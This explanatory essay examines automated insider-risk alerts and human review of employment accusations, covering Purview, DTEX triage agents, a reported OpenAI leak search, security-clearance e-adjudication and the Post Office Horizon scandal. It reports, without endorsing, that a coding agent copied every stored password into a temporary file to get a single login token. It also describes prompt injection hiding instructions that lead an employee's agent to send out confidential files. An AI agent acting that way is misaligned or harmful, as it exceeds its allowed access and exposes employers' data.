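Purview can receive HR data before there is any alert, but HR staff may get involved much later or not at all. Microsoft's *Plan for Insider Risk Management* recommends a planning team in which HR provides context on role changes and departures, and lawyers handle escalated cases. In a longer version of this advice, Microsoft suggests that customers consider involving both HR and legal staff throughout. Microsoft doesn't describe any step at which the software requires either group to agree.

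According to Microsoft's *Take action on insider risk management cases*, an alert becomes a case only when a person opens one. The investigator can then read copies of the files and emails involved, request information from human resources through an automated workflow, or escalate the case to the legal team through eDiscovery. Microsoft says that most of the actions behind alerts are accidental, and recommends a reminder email as an effective response to these.

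Another workflow notifies the employee's manager that she has an alert. This could be useful, because the manager may have asked her to copy the files. But if the investigator sends the notice before establishing any facts, the manager learns only that security suspects her. Asking him a neutral question about her recent work would get the same information and do less damage.

To close a case, the investigator has to choose between "Benign" and "Confirmed policy violation". Microsoft intends the second label for alerts the reviewer considers "risky, serious, or the result of malicious intent". That definition is too broad for the label, because an engineer who copied 4,000 files with her manager's permission may have done something risky without violating any policy.

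Marking someone as a confirmed violator is a finding, and in this workflow a security investigator can make it without consulting a lawyer or hearing from the employee. Microsoft also makes case notes permanent, so an investigator can't hide a mistake, but the original accusation stays on record even after someone corrects it. A company could avoid the problem by using the label only after human resources has made a finding through its normal process.

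### What Microsoft requires of employers

In its setup guide for Purview, Microsoft tells customers that they "must conduct their own full investigation" of behaviour, character or performance materially related to employment, and must not rely only on Purview's insights. It also makes them solely responsible for complying with the law.

This rules out dismissing the engineer because of a risk score. But Microsoft does not define a full investigation, so someone who reads Purview's activity chart, its copies of the files and Copilot's summary might think they have done one. That evidence would all have come from Purview and would not show what her manager told her.

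The April 2025 version of Microsoft's code of conduct for customers of its AI services forbids them to make decisions "without appropriate human oversight" in applications that could have a consequential impact on someone's employment opportunities. It also bans predictive profiling that leads to unfair or unfavourable treatment. These rules mainly address applications that customers build, so it is unclear whether they cover the ready-made triage agent. Even if they do, a company could claim that an analyst's glance at each alert was appropriate oversight.

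The security industry gives similar advice. *Recommendations when Using AI in Insider Risk Management* (2025), published by INSA, an American association of intelligence and security organizations, tells companies to treat AI output as decision support rather than definitive judgement. It warns of legal and reputational risks if they act on false positives without enough human validation. But it also recommends using AI to monitor staff for "disengagement" by looking for changes of tone in their messages and dips in productivity. Those signs could equally come from illness, a bad manager or plans to change jobs, so a company that follows this advice will need human reviewers even more.

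### DTEX's optional reviewer

DTEX, the insider-risk vendor whose estimate of theft by departing employees appeared in the worked example, gives people a smaller role. Its *Guarding Autonomous Agents* presents Triage Guardian as the first "fully autonomous" multi-agent triage system. An analyst agent investigates what an AI agent and its owner did before, during and after an event. A reviewer agent then assesses the evidence and the risk determination. The system gathers more material if needed, checks its reasoning against confidence and quality thresholds, and writes a summary with a confidence score.

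DTEX describes human review of the conclusions as optional. A Triage Guardian conclusion that nobody acts on apparently stands, whereas a Purview alert that nobody acts on does not become a case. DTEX does not explain what can follow from a conclusion or mention employment decisions. Optional review is reasonable if the conclusion only closes an alert about a misconfigured coding agent. However, the system also examines the agent's owner and checks whether a human is "driving, manipulating, or redirecting" the agent. A conclusion that the owner did so deliberately is a claim about a person's intent.

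The reviewer agent may catch some errors, but it works from the same evidence as the analyst agent and could make the same mistakes, as the models in Flynt's simulation did. DTEX does not say whether its two agents use different models or how often the reviewer overturns the analyst. Neither agent appears to ask the owner for an explanation.

### OpenAI's reported search for leakers

In February 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI uses a "special version" of ChatGPT to track down leaks. Its only source was an unnamed person familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, OpenAI's security team gives the system a news article about the company's internal affairs. The system has access to internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email. It finds the files or channels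 that contain the published information and shows who had access to them.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way, or what makes this version special. The Decoder points out that OpenAI's engineers had recently described an internal agent with access to Slack and Google Docs that could be used for this. A single anonymous source is weak evidence, but the description is plausible. Anthropic's CLUE can already search the same kinds of material.

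Purview and CLUE usually start with something an account did, whereas the reported search starts with an article and works back to a list of people, most of whom have done nothing unusual. The list will also be incomplete. It will include someone who discussed the news openly on Slack, but may miss someone who heard it in a meeting or read it over a colleague's shoulder.

### Why access is weak evidence

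Suppose 200 people could open the document that contains the leaked information, and one of them is the leaker. The security team checks the logs for anyone who opened it shortly before publication, since that seems suspicious. Suppose also that there is a 90% chance the leaker did this, and that 20% of the others did too because they were working on the project or were curious.

About 40 of the 199 innocent people then fit the pattern. If *n* is the number of people with access, the probability that any one person who fits is the leaker is:

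0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2(*n* − 1)) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 39.8) ≈ 0.022

If 200 people could open the document, someone who fits the clue has about a 2% chance of being the leaker, up from 0.5% before anyone checked the logs. That still leaves a 98% chance that the person is innocent. If there is also a 30% chance that the leaker was never among the 200, the figure falls to about 1.6%. If only five people could open the document, someone who fits has a 53% chance of being the leaker, which may justify a careful investigation but not a dismissal.

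More clues can raise the probability quickly. With 200 people and clues of the same strength, two clues bring it to 9%, three to 31% and four to 67%. Six are needed to exceed the 95% threshold for dismissal in the earlier example. This calculation also assumes that the clues are independent, so that an innocent person who fits one is no more likely to fit the next. But an employee assigned to the project would open the document, search for related files and discuss it on Slack, and so would fit three clues for one innocent reason.

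A language model could obscure this weakness by presenting the clues as a story. "She opened the file on Monday, messaged a colleague about it on Tuesday, and the article appeared on Thursday" sounds damning even if many other employees did the same. A reviewer should therefore see how many people fit each clue before seeing any names. Evidence that the employee contacted the reporter would be far stronger than a longer account of her access, though it would not show what she disclosed.

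### Person, intruder or AI agent

Before treating activity on an employee's account as her misconduct, a reviewer has to rule out several other explanations:

| Explanation | What to check |
|---|---|
| An intruder stole her login | Unfamiliar devices, addresses or sign-in methods, and whether she was active elsewhere at the time |
| Someone else used her device | Who had access to it, where she was, and whether the session was already open |
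| An AI agent acted under her identity | Agent logs, which program started the action, and what she had asked the agent to do |
| The activity was part of her work | Her manager, her assignments and what colleagues on the same project did |
| The law protected the disclosure | What she disclosed, to whom and why, with advice from a lawyer |

AI agents have made it harder to attribute activity to an employee. Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, analysed about 16.9 million alerts for the security company Intezer. About 73,000 of them involved AI tools, and the monthly number rose by 685% between February and June 2026. Coding agents run commands on employees' computers with the employees' credentials, so the commands appear in the logs under the names of people who often did not know about them. Before such agents became common, suspicious activity that a user knew nothing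 about usually pointed to an intruder. Now the analyst first has to find out whether an AI tool did it.

Intezer classed 94.1% of these alerts as noise, 5.8% as real risks and 0.02% as real attacks. It sells automated triage and made the classifications itself, so the exact shares deserve some caution. In one of its examples, an agent copied every password stored on a Mac into a temporary file to get a single login token. Someone reading the log could easily mistake this for an employee stealing credentials.

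An intruder can also use an employee's agent. Clinton warns of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The agent could then send out confidential files from the employee's account. Checks for stolen passwords would not detect this, because the activity would come from the employee's usual device and genuine login.

Clinton's solution is to have the logs show whether the agent or the user took each action. For Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, administrators can stream to their security systems a record of every tool the agent uses. As of July 2026, however, Anthropic's formal audit logs did not capture Cowork activity, so an investigator who consulted only those logs would not see what the agent had done.

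Microsoft recommends giving each of its Purview agents a separate identity for a similar reason. Customers can instead run the triage agent under the identity of the person who sets it up. Purview then associates all the agent's activity with that person, so its actions could be mistaken for theirs.

Clinton holds that an employee who uses a personal agent is accountable for the outcome, as she is for anything else done with her credentials. This rule is sensible for deciding who must clean up a mistake, and an employee who switched off the agent's safeguards may deserve a warning. But she is guilty of theft only if she knew what the agent was doing, so the investigator needs to see her instructions to it as well as its actions.

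### Leaks that the law protects

More accurate attribution usually protects innocent employees. But a leak search can do harm even when it correctly identifies the source, because the employee may have had a legal right to disclose the information.

In 2025, California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53. *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed Or Vetoed in 2025* (Mithani, 2025) notes that the act protects whistleblowers at large AI companies. But it protects only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. It covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not to journalists.

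Other laws protect more people. California's general whistleblower statute covers employees in any industry who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or a supervisor. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule forbids companies from obstructing people who want to contact the commission about possible securities violations, including by enforcing confidentiality agreements.

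Disclosures to the press have less protection, but the National Labor Relations Act covers some of them. It gives most private-sector employees who are not supervisors the right to act together over pay and working conditions, which can include talking to reporters. An engineer who described a dispute over working hours might be protected, while a colleague who gave the same reporter the design of an unreleased model probably would not be. A single article could contain both kinds of information from different people.

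A system that matches text to files cannot settle these questions. It might show that an employee opened a safety report and sent it outside the company, but not that the recipient was her lawyer. If she reported a danger to a regulator and the news later reached the press, she would look like the leaker even if someone else had spoken to the reporter. Searching Slack and email could also expose colleagues who discussed whether to complain but leaked nothing.

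A lawyer should read the article before the security team runs the search. If the article concerns safety failures, suspected lawbreaking or working conditions, the lawyer can narrow the search or stop it. Once the security team has a list of names, the company will have difficulty showing that a later dismissal had nothing to do with a protected report.

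## US security clearances, where software may approve but people must refuse

Microsoft lets its customers decide how much of a case software should handle. The US government has instead used a fixed rule for some security clearances, which allow people to see classified information. Under this rule, software may approve applicants with clean records, but only a person may refuse a clearance.

Someone who is refused a clearance can lose their job, because keeping a clearance may be a condition of employment, as Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues explain in *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide from the research organization RAND. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out more than 95% of the government's background investigations. DCSA (2025) counted about 722,800 adjudications, the decisions that follow an investigation, in fiscal year 2025.

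### How software approves a case

Electronic adjudication starts once the investigators have finished. *eAdjudication* (Baweja, Morse and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Defense Department's personnel security research centre, describes how software compares every answer in the applicant's questionnaire and every check in the investigation summary with a list of permissible values. If all of them are on the list, the software approves the applicant. Otherwise the case goes to a human adjudicator, even if the applicant only misremembered the month of a graduation.

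The U.S. Army's *Adjudicative Guidelines* require a clearance decision to be an overall common-sense determination that considers the good and the bad in a person's record. Adjudicators therefore have to weigh facts against each other, which the software does not do. For example, an adjudicator can decide that an old debt no longer matters because the applicant has repaid it, while the software can only register that there was a debt. This is a good reason to let the software approve clearances but not refuse them, since approving a clean record takes much less judgement than deciding how serious a problem is.

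Baweja and colleagues ran the software on 6,331 investigations for Secret-level clearances, most of which closed in late 2018. These are some of the rules that stopped the most cases (one case could break several):

| What the software checked | What it accepted | Cases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators' code for the seriousness of the case | No issues | 4,248 |
| Relatives' citizenship | United States | 1,114 |
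| Registration for a possible military draft | Yes | 1,028 |
| Police record in the past seven years | None | 683 |
| Illegal drug use | None | 468 |
| Foreign contacts | None | 267 |

Some of these failures were unrelated to trustworthiness. Boys under 18 failed the draft registration rule because they were too young to register. Applicants with a foreign relative, most often a Mexican one, could not pass even if the rest of their record was clean.

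Under the rules then in use, the software approved 3.5% of the Secret-level cases. In a second sample of 2,694 investigations, for lower-risk jobs and identity cards, it approved 15.9%. Both figures come from test samples, so the government-wide shares may have been different.

Of the 6,107 Secret-level cases that the software would have referred to an adjudicator, people had approved 6,106. A referral would therefore have a precision of about 0.02% as a sign that the applicant was unfit, and an adjudicator should not count it against her.

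The researchers also tried accepting more values, which raised the Secret-level share to 12.4%. Accepting "undeliverable" as the result of an inquiry to a former employer was one of the most useful changes. It saves adjudicators a lot of work, but it treats a letter that nobody received the same as a clean reply.

### Wrongful approvals

The software did not approve anyone in either sample whose case had ended unfavourably. This is limited evidence, because there were hardly any such cases. The Secret-level sample contained one, and that person had not been refused, as the government was still waiting for a reply to its concerns. The other sample contained 12, of which only one was a denial. The researchers cautiously counted the other 11 as unfavourable because they were approvals that came with a warning or after further review.

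Even if the software wrongly approved one in five unfavourable cases, there would be about a 7% chance of seeing no mistakes among 12 such cases (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07). The samples probably also left out many of the hardest cases, because the researchers selected recently completed Secret-level cases and contested ones take longer to complete. They also dropped 246 cases from the lower-risk sample because adjudicators had transferred them to another part of the department and the outcome was unclear.

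Mistakes are harder to find once the system is in use. The researchers could compare the software's decisions with people's only because people had decided the same cases. In practice, no adjudicator reads the file when the software approves someone. Later monitoring may reveal a new arrest, but it is less likely to reveal something that was already in the file.

The government could look for such mistakes by sending adjudicators a random sample of the cases the software approved, without telling them about the approvals. If one approval in 200 were wrong, a sample of 600 would have a 95% chance of including at least one wrong approval, though the adjudicator would still have to notice it.

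### The position in 2026

The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) describes eVetting, a service that "automates the adjudication of less complex cases" and gets people to work weeks faster. This appears to be electronic adjudication under a newer name. The council, which oversees reform of federal vetting, counts 39 agencies that use it, up from 12 in 2018, and wants 68. The report does not give the share of cases that software decides or confirm that the software is still limited to approvals.

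DCSA (2026) promises in its strategic plan that "people will own every trust decision". This is hard to reconcile with automatic approval, unless writing the rules for a decision counts as owning it. According to DCSA's *e-Adjudication*, officials from several agencies met in May 2016 to develop the government-wide rules, so people chose in advance which answers were harmless. But they knew nothing about the particular applicant. Having people write the rules may be enough for an approval, where the applicant has no complaint, but it would be a poor defence of an automatic refusal.

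### Checking people who already have clearances

Clearance holders used to face a new investigation every five to ten years. DCSA ended these periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, in June 2026, and now relies on continuous vetting, which uses automated checks to look for new information about some 4.18 million federal employees and contractors. According to Walsh and colleagues, the checks cover terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit, public records and information specific to the agency. One source is Rap Back, an FBI service that keeps people's fingerprints and reports changes to their criminal records in real time. DCSA extended it to more contractors in February (DCSA, 2026).

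When a check raises an alert, staff first need to confirm that the record belongs to the right person. A fingerprint match is strong evidence that it does, but a court record that matches only a name could belong to a stranger. Staff may also already know about the issue, because clearance holders must report many changes and problems themselves. If the information is new, staff still have to decide whether it matters, since a missed payment can raise an alert just as an arrest for selling secrets can.

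The federal government's human resources agency, OPM (2026), states in its manual on suitability for federal jobs, revised September 2, that an alert alone "is not evidence". An agency must confirm with credible and verifiable evidence that the conduct occurred before deciding that someone is unsuitable. The manual doesn't cover clearances, but the same reasoning applies to them.

OPM's examples of corroborating evidence include court records, financial records, and computer or badge logs. A log can corroborate an alert about an arrest or a debt because it comes from a different source. It could not corroborate the alert about the engineer who downloaded 4,000 files, because that alert came from the logs.

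OPM also forbids agencies to base a suitability case on classified or restricted information. Agencies must establish the conduct through sources they can show the person, so that she can respond. Removing the restricted documents from the file is not enough if nothing else in it proves the allegation.

### How many alerts, and what becomes of them

The volume of alerts makes careful checking difficult. Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, reports that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in a quarter, and that reviews took 13 days on average. The department classed 92% of the alerts as low-risk, 6% as medium and 2% as high, so about 40,000 were medium- or high-risk.

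The 13-day average is a poor guide to how long those 40,000 took. If the low-risk alerts took ten days each, the others would have averaged nearly seven weeks. The total is also hard to compare with other agencies' totals. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows fewer than 180,000 DCSA alerts in every quarter, although DCSA vets millions of people, so Homeland Security is probably counting something different.

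At DCSA, the backlog of alerts that need further investigation tripled in one quarter, from 9,000 to 27,000. The council separates alerts about previously reported matters from alerts about new ones, but it does not report how many people lost a clearance, so outsiders cannot calculate the alerts' precision. The published counts also need caution, because the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that 86% of the continuous-vetting data it examined from seven agencies was inaccurate or incomplete in the third quarter of fiscal 2024.

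### Before someone loses a clearance

A person who faces refusal or loss of a clearance has formal rights. For employees of defence contractors, the main rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 5220.6* (1992), and eCFR's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Program* (2026) shows that the corresponding regulation was still in force in July. A contested case usually goes like this:

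1. The government sends a statement of reasons, which sets out its concerns in writing.
2. The employee replies and can ask for a hearing. Executive Order 12968, issued in 1995, also provides for access to the documents behind the decision, as far as national security permits.
3. An administrative judge considers the evidence and gives a written decision.
4. The employee receives notice of how to appeal.

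Other agencies have different appeal procedures and deadlines.

These steps can change the result. In *ISCR Case No. 20-03158*, DCSA had raised concerns about an applicant's finances and personal conduct. Ricciardello (2021) found that the applicant had answered both concerns, and she granted eligibility. If the process had ended with the first official to see a problem, the applicant would probably have been denied. A rule that only people may refuse would not have helped, because people raised the concerns.

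The hearing is still harder on the employee than a disciplinary case in which the employer must prove misconduct. In a 2025 case at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which hears contractors' cases, the issue was whether granting a clearance was clearly consistent with national security. Under that test, doubt counts against the employee. The test may be reasonable for access to state secrets, but a company that copied it would dismiss people because it could not rule out their guilt.

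The process is also slow. Ricciardello gave her decision just over a year after the statement of reasons. In the 2025 case, the applicant asked for a hearing on February 7, but the office did not issue a hearing notice until May 2.

### Suspension before the hearing

The government can suspend a clearance before the employee has had any of these opportunities. This is a form of containment, because waiting a year for a judge would be reckless if she might be passing secrets to a foreign government. An engineer with a locked account may lose an afternoon, but a contractor's employee with a suspended clearance may be unable to do her job for months. If her employer has no unclassified work for her, it may stop paying her or dismiss her.

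Dismissal can then end the case that might have cleared the employee. Under the 1992 directive, proceedings end when the person no longer needs access to classified information, which is normally true once she loses her job. There are exceptions if a hearing has begun or a decision has already been made. An employee whose clearance is suspended can also keep the case open by asking in writing, if she knows to do so.

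Federal employees who face removal as unsuitable have more protection. While OPM considers a case, the employing agency can restrict the employee's access, move her to lower-risk duties or put her on administrative leave. Once OPM proposes action, the agency must keep her in paid status for the full 30-day notice period.

### Delay without a decision

The one-way rule protects people from losing a clearance because a machine misread their record, but they can still face delays. Jamison reports that LaToya Coleman, a security executive at the contractor MANTECH, told a government advisory committee in September 2026 that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving into new positions or programs. Those employees had not necessarily done anything wrong, and because no one had issued a refusal, they had nothing to appeal.

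OPM's rules for suitability cases have a similar effect. When an agency refers an employee's conduct to OPM, it flags her record. OPM says a pending case is not a finding of unsuitability, but other agencies must not appoint her or make her a final job offer until the case is resolved. This stops someone from escaping an investigation by changing jobs, but an innocent employee can lose an offer while she waits.

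Applicants with foreign relatives were among those whose cases always went to a person, so they had to wait for a decision that others could get automatically. The rule would be fairer if human decisions had deadlines and the government published waiting times for each reason that software refers a case. Letting the software accept more harmless answers would also help, provided someone checked the additional approvals.

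### How much a private employer can copy

A private employer could adopt the same rule for its own alerts, and Elastic's automatic closures already work roughly this way. The employer would also need to treat an alert as a reason to look for evidence, as OPM does.

Private employers would find it harder to copy the rights that make human refusal worth having. Most American private employers can dismiss someone without a hearing unless a contract, a union agreement or a particular law prevents it. In many companies, the people who investigate an employee also advise on whether to dismiss her, and any appeal goes to another manager. An employer could give written reasons, show the employee the evidence and let someone outside the investigation decide. If it doesn't, the employee may have to sue to see the logs the company used against her.

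## The Post Office Horizon case, where people trusted the computer's figures

Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, showed shortfalls in branches where no money was missing. More than 500 people who had run post offices sued, and in 2019 a judge agreed with them that the Post Office's records were unreliable. Horizon was ordinary software from the technology company Fujitsu and had no AI in it. The case is relevant here because people made every important decision about the accused, including whether to suspend, prosecute and convict them, so a rule that only a person may decide would not have protected anyone.

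Most of the accused were subpostmasters, contractors who ran a branch, often inside their own shop. Because they were not employees, they generally could not claim unfair dismissal when the Post Office ended their contracts. Some employees, such as branch managers and counter staff, also came under suspicion and could lose their jobs.

### From a shortfall to a prosecution

The Post Office began installing Horizon in 1999. Staff entered each sale, payment and delivery of cash at the counter, and the system calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. At the end of each accounting period, the subpostmaster counted what was there:

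shortfall = Horizon's figure − the amount counted

A shortfall looks the same whether someone has stolen cash from the branch or a software fault has inflated Horizon's figure for the cash that should be there. In one fault, named after the Scottish town of Dalmellington, a clerk recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash and pressed Enter again when the screen did not move on. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, for a total of £32,000, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

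The Post Office told subpostmasters that their contracts made them responsible for shortfalls. Many repaid money that nobody had taken. Others could not afford to pay and needed to open the next day, so they signed accounts that they knew did not match their cash, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting. The Post Office had its own investigators, and in England and Wales it brought most of the prosecutions itself.

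About 1,000 people faced prosecution and 236 went to prison, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*, which summarizes the first volume of the public inquiry's report. The Post Office wrongly suspended thousands or ended their contracts. The report also links 13 suicides to the scandal. One subpostmaster, Jayakanthan Sivasubramaniam, killed himself hours after investigators came to his branch and alleged that £179,000 was missing, according to NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide*.

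### What Lee Castleton could not obtain

Lee Castleton took over a branch in Bridlington, Yorkshire, in 2003. Early the next year, Horizon began to show shortfalls that he could not explain, and he called the Post Office's helpline 91 times. In March 2004, auditors counted the cash and stock, compared the total with Horizon's figure and reported about £25,000 missing. Post Office managers suspended him and later ended his contract.

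The auditors confirmed that the branch held less than Horizon's figure, as Castleton had already told the helpline, but they did not test whether the figure was right. Their visit could have made the case against him look stronger to anyone who read the file, although it added almost no evidence that he had taken or lost anything.

Castleton refused to pay, so the Post Office sued him. He could not afford a lawyer for the trial and represented himself. Because he had signed the branch's accounts, the judge held that he had to prove them wrong. To do that he needed Fujitsu's internal records of faults at other branches, which he did not have. In January 2007, the High Court ordered him to pay the shortfall and about £321,000 in legal costs, which bankrupted him.

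Castleton's case was civil, so he did not face prison, but criminal defendants had the same difficulty getting evidence. The Post Office held the evidence, decided whether to prosecute them and stood to recover the money.

In some cases, Post Office staff did look for a cause. Pamela Stubbs had a good record of more than two decades at a branch her husband had run before her. *Post Office Group Litigation*, a judgment published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, notes that staff tried to get an explanation of her shortfalls from Fujitsu. The Post Office called none of them as witnesses, so the judge could not establish what they knew, how many similar cases they had seen, or whether they gave any weight to her record.

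### Why people at every stage missed the error

In the High Court's *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd (No 6)* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs, errors and defects in Horizon had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's records remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, so an entry in the accounts did not prove that someone in the branch had made it.

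By then, people had reviewed the figures at four stages:

| Stage | What people examined | What could have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Cash and stock, against Horizon's total | Delivery notes and other records from outside Horizon |
| Investigation | The subpostmaster's explanation | Fujitsu's records of known faults |
| Decision to prosecute | Signed accounts and Horizon reports | Similar complaints from other branches |
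| Trial | Whether the defendant could cast doubt on Horizon | Any of these, if the defence had them |

Having several reviewers helps only if they can make different mistakes. If four people each independently caught half of all false accusations, only about 6% would get past all of them (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06), but if all four accepted the same wrong figure, every false accusation based on it would get through. The courts had the last chance to catch these errors, yet only 50 to 60 of the roughly 1,000 people prosecuted were not convicted. Some defendants may have been guilty. Many pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a theft charge, so no jury heard a challenge to Horizon in their cases.

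Investigators assumed that money was missing and asked where it had gone. An innocent person could not answer, because the money had never existed, and investigators could take her silence as a sign of guilt. The engineer in the earlier example would face the same problem if an investigator asked her to explain 4,000 downloads when the true number was 400.

Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the inquiry, found that Fujitsu employees knew about bugs in the Horizon software and that Post Office officials should have known. Payne (2025), in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*, reports his finding that the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" when it prosecuted subpostmasters. Prosecutors who knew about the faults could have checked whether any of them explained the shortfall, but defendants could hardly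 ask for that check without knowing the faults existed.

The Post Office also did not treat repeated complaints as evidence about Horizon. One subpostmaster who blames the computer may be making an excuse, but when hundreds who have never met report the same problem, a fault is a much better explanation. A reviewer who handles one file at a time sees only what looks like an excuse, unless the organization collects complaints and shows each reviewer the total.

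The Post Office eventually brought in outside forensic accountants, Second Sight, but it kept the power to end their investigation if the findings became inconvenient. It dismissed them in 2015 and closed its mediation scheme at around the same time, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. It then spent more than £100 million of public money fighting the subpostmasters in court.

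The subpostmasters succeeded partly because they sued together. Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), who are barristers, conclude from the case in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* that litigants need a realistic argument supported by careful expert and factual evidence. One person with a £25,000 debt can rarely pay for that. Even the group kept little of its £58 million settlement, because most of it went on legal fees.

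### The presumption that computers work

English law made Horizon's figures harder to challenge. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes a common-law presumption that computers work properly. A prosecutor can therefore rely on a computer record without first proving that the system worked, unless the defence produces some evidence of a fault.

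The law used to be stricter, because section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on computer evidence to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it had been operating properly, and that any faults had not affected its output. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the Law Commission's advice, as Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, recounts in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Horizon reached its first branches that year.

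There is a reasonable case for some presumption that computers work correctly. Most prosecutions now involve computer evidence such as phone data, camera footage or bank records, and little of it is disputed. If prosecutors had to call an engineer to vouch for each item, trials would take much longer and the result would seldom change.

The party who must show a fault often has no access to the system. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* argues that the evidence needed to rebut the presumption is unlikely to be available without that access. A defendant can ask the court to order disclosure, which would require the other side to hand over relevant records. But the judge may want a specific reason to suspect a fault, and the defendant may need the records to find one. *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), from the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies in London, found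 that judges often refuse such requests.

A presumption that is sensible for a single well-tested device is also much weaker for a large system that its supplier keeps changing. Horizon could process nearly every transaction correctly and still produce false shortfalls in hundreds of branches. Suppose a system handles ten million transactions a week and creates a false discrepancy in one of every million. It is 99.9999% accurate but produces about 520 false discrepancies a year. As with the insider detectors, a high accuracy rate does not make a particular accusation reliable.

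### Attempts to change the rule

The government asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. In February 2026, Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to bring back section 69 but withdrew it after a debate. Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that the minister Lord Stockwood said work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion".

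Chakrabarti returned in March with a narrower proposal. It would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. This answers the practical objection to section 69, since undisputed records would need no proof. But whether a challenge was reasonable would still depend on what the defendant had been able to find out.

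She withdrew this amendment too. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House that the responsible minister seemed determined to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases, rather than through a new statute. According to Parallel Parliament, he also summarised a letter from the minister about the rules in other countries. France requires parties to show that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India sets a strict authentication process by statute. Arbuthnot pointed out that criminal courts in all three countries still function.

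The presumption was therefore still in force after the March debate. New rules requiring prosecutors to disclose known faults early could help, but they would need to cover more than criminal trials. Arbuthnot asked for matching changes in civil procedure, which would matter to someone in Castleton's position. Another peer, Baroness Kidron, asked how a person accused because of a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence, and her question was still open when the amendments were withdrawn.

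An internal disciplinary hearing follows neither set of rules. An employer can still adopt the sensible part of the March proposal by accepting undisputed logs and testing them when the employee gives a reason to doubt them. The employer would have to tell the employee enough about the system for her to find such a reason.

### Convictions and redress by 2026

Courts had begun to overturn convictions one at a time, but in 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash the rest as a group. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026), citing a committee of MPs, reports that the Act quashed 611 convictions. Another 174 people had not answered official letters asking for information about convictions that might qualify. A lawyer for claimants suggested that many could not face the letters after what had happened to them.

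By September 30, 2026, the government had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants and settled 87% of the claims it had received, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. About 1,000 people faced prosecution, so they make up at most about 7% of those claimants. The great majority lost money, contracts or reputations without a criminal trial, so better rules of evidence in the criminal courts would not have helped them directly.

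Payment has been slow. The MPs' committee found that even fixed-sum offers took an average of 143 days, against a target of 30, and that claims needing full assessment took 450. Fujitsu had accepted a moral obligation to contribute but had not yet paid anything. A new independent review will consider claimants who were told by officials that they didn't have enough evidence for a fixed sum. Some people are therefore still trying to prove their losses with records from branches they left long ago.

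The inquiry has not finished. Its first volume, published in July 2025, covers the human impact and redress. Williams (2026) said in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* in July 2026 that the other five volumes were still some months from completion. They will trace Horizon's history and the decisions around it, including his detailed account of who knew about the faults and when.

### What a reviewer needs

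A reviewer first needs the raw records of the individual events behind a total, and something from outside the system to compare them with. In the Dalmellington example, comparing the four identical entries with the single delivery note for £8,000 would have revealed the fault quickly. In the engineer's case, the reviewer should ask for the list of downloads rather than the count. The list might show that a backup program had copied the same 400 files ten times.

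The reviewer also needs the system's error history, including known faults, past false alerts from the same rule, complaints by other employees and any changes made around the date in question. For an AI triage system, the history has to identify the model and prompt that produced the result, because an old version's mistakes may be a poor guide to the new one. The company should also give the relevant parts to the employee, who may recognize a fault that the reviewer would miss, such as a program that always restarts its downloads when her connection drops.

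Finally, the reviewer must be independent of the people who run the system. Security staff will have to explain how a detection rule works, and the reviewer should listen to them. But they may have chosen the product or written the rule, which gives them a reason to defend it. Someone else should decide whether their explanation is good enough, with the power to demand more records and to drop the case. That person should not lose the job for using this power, as Second Sight did. An independent reviewer can still have automation bias, and an outsider with no technical knowledge may defer to the software even more readily.

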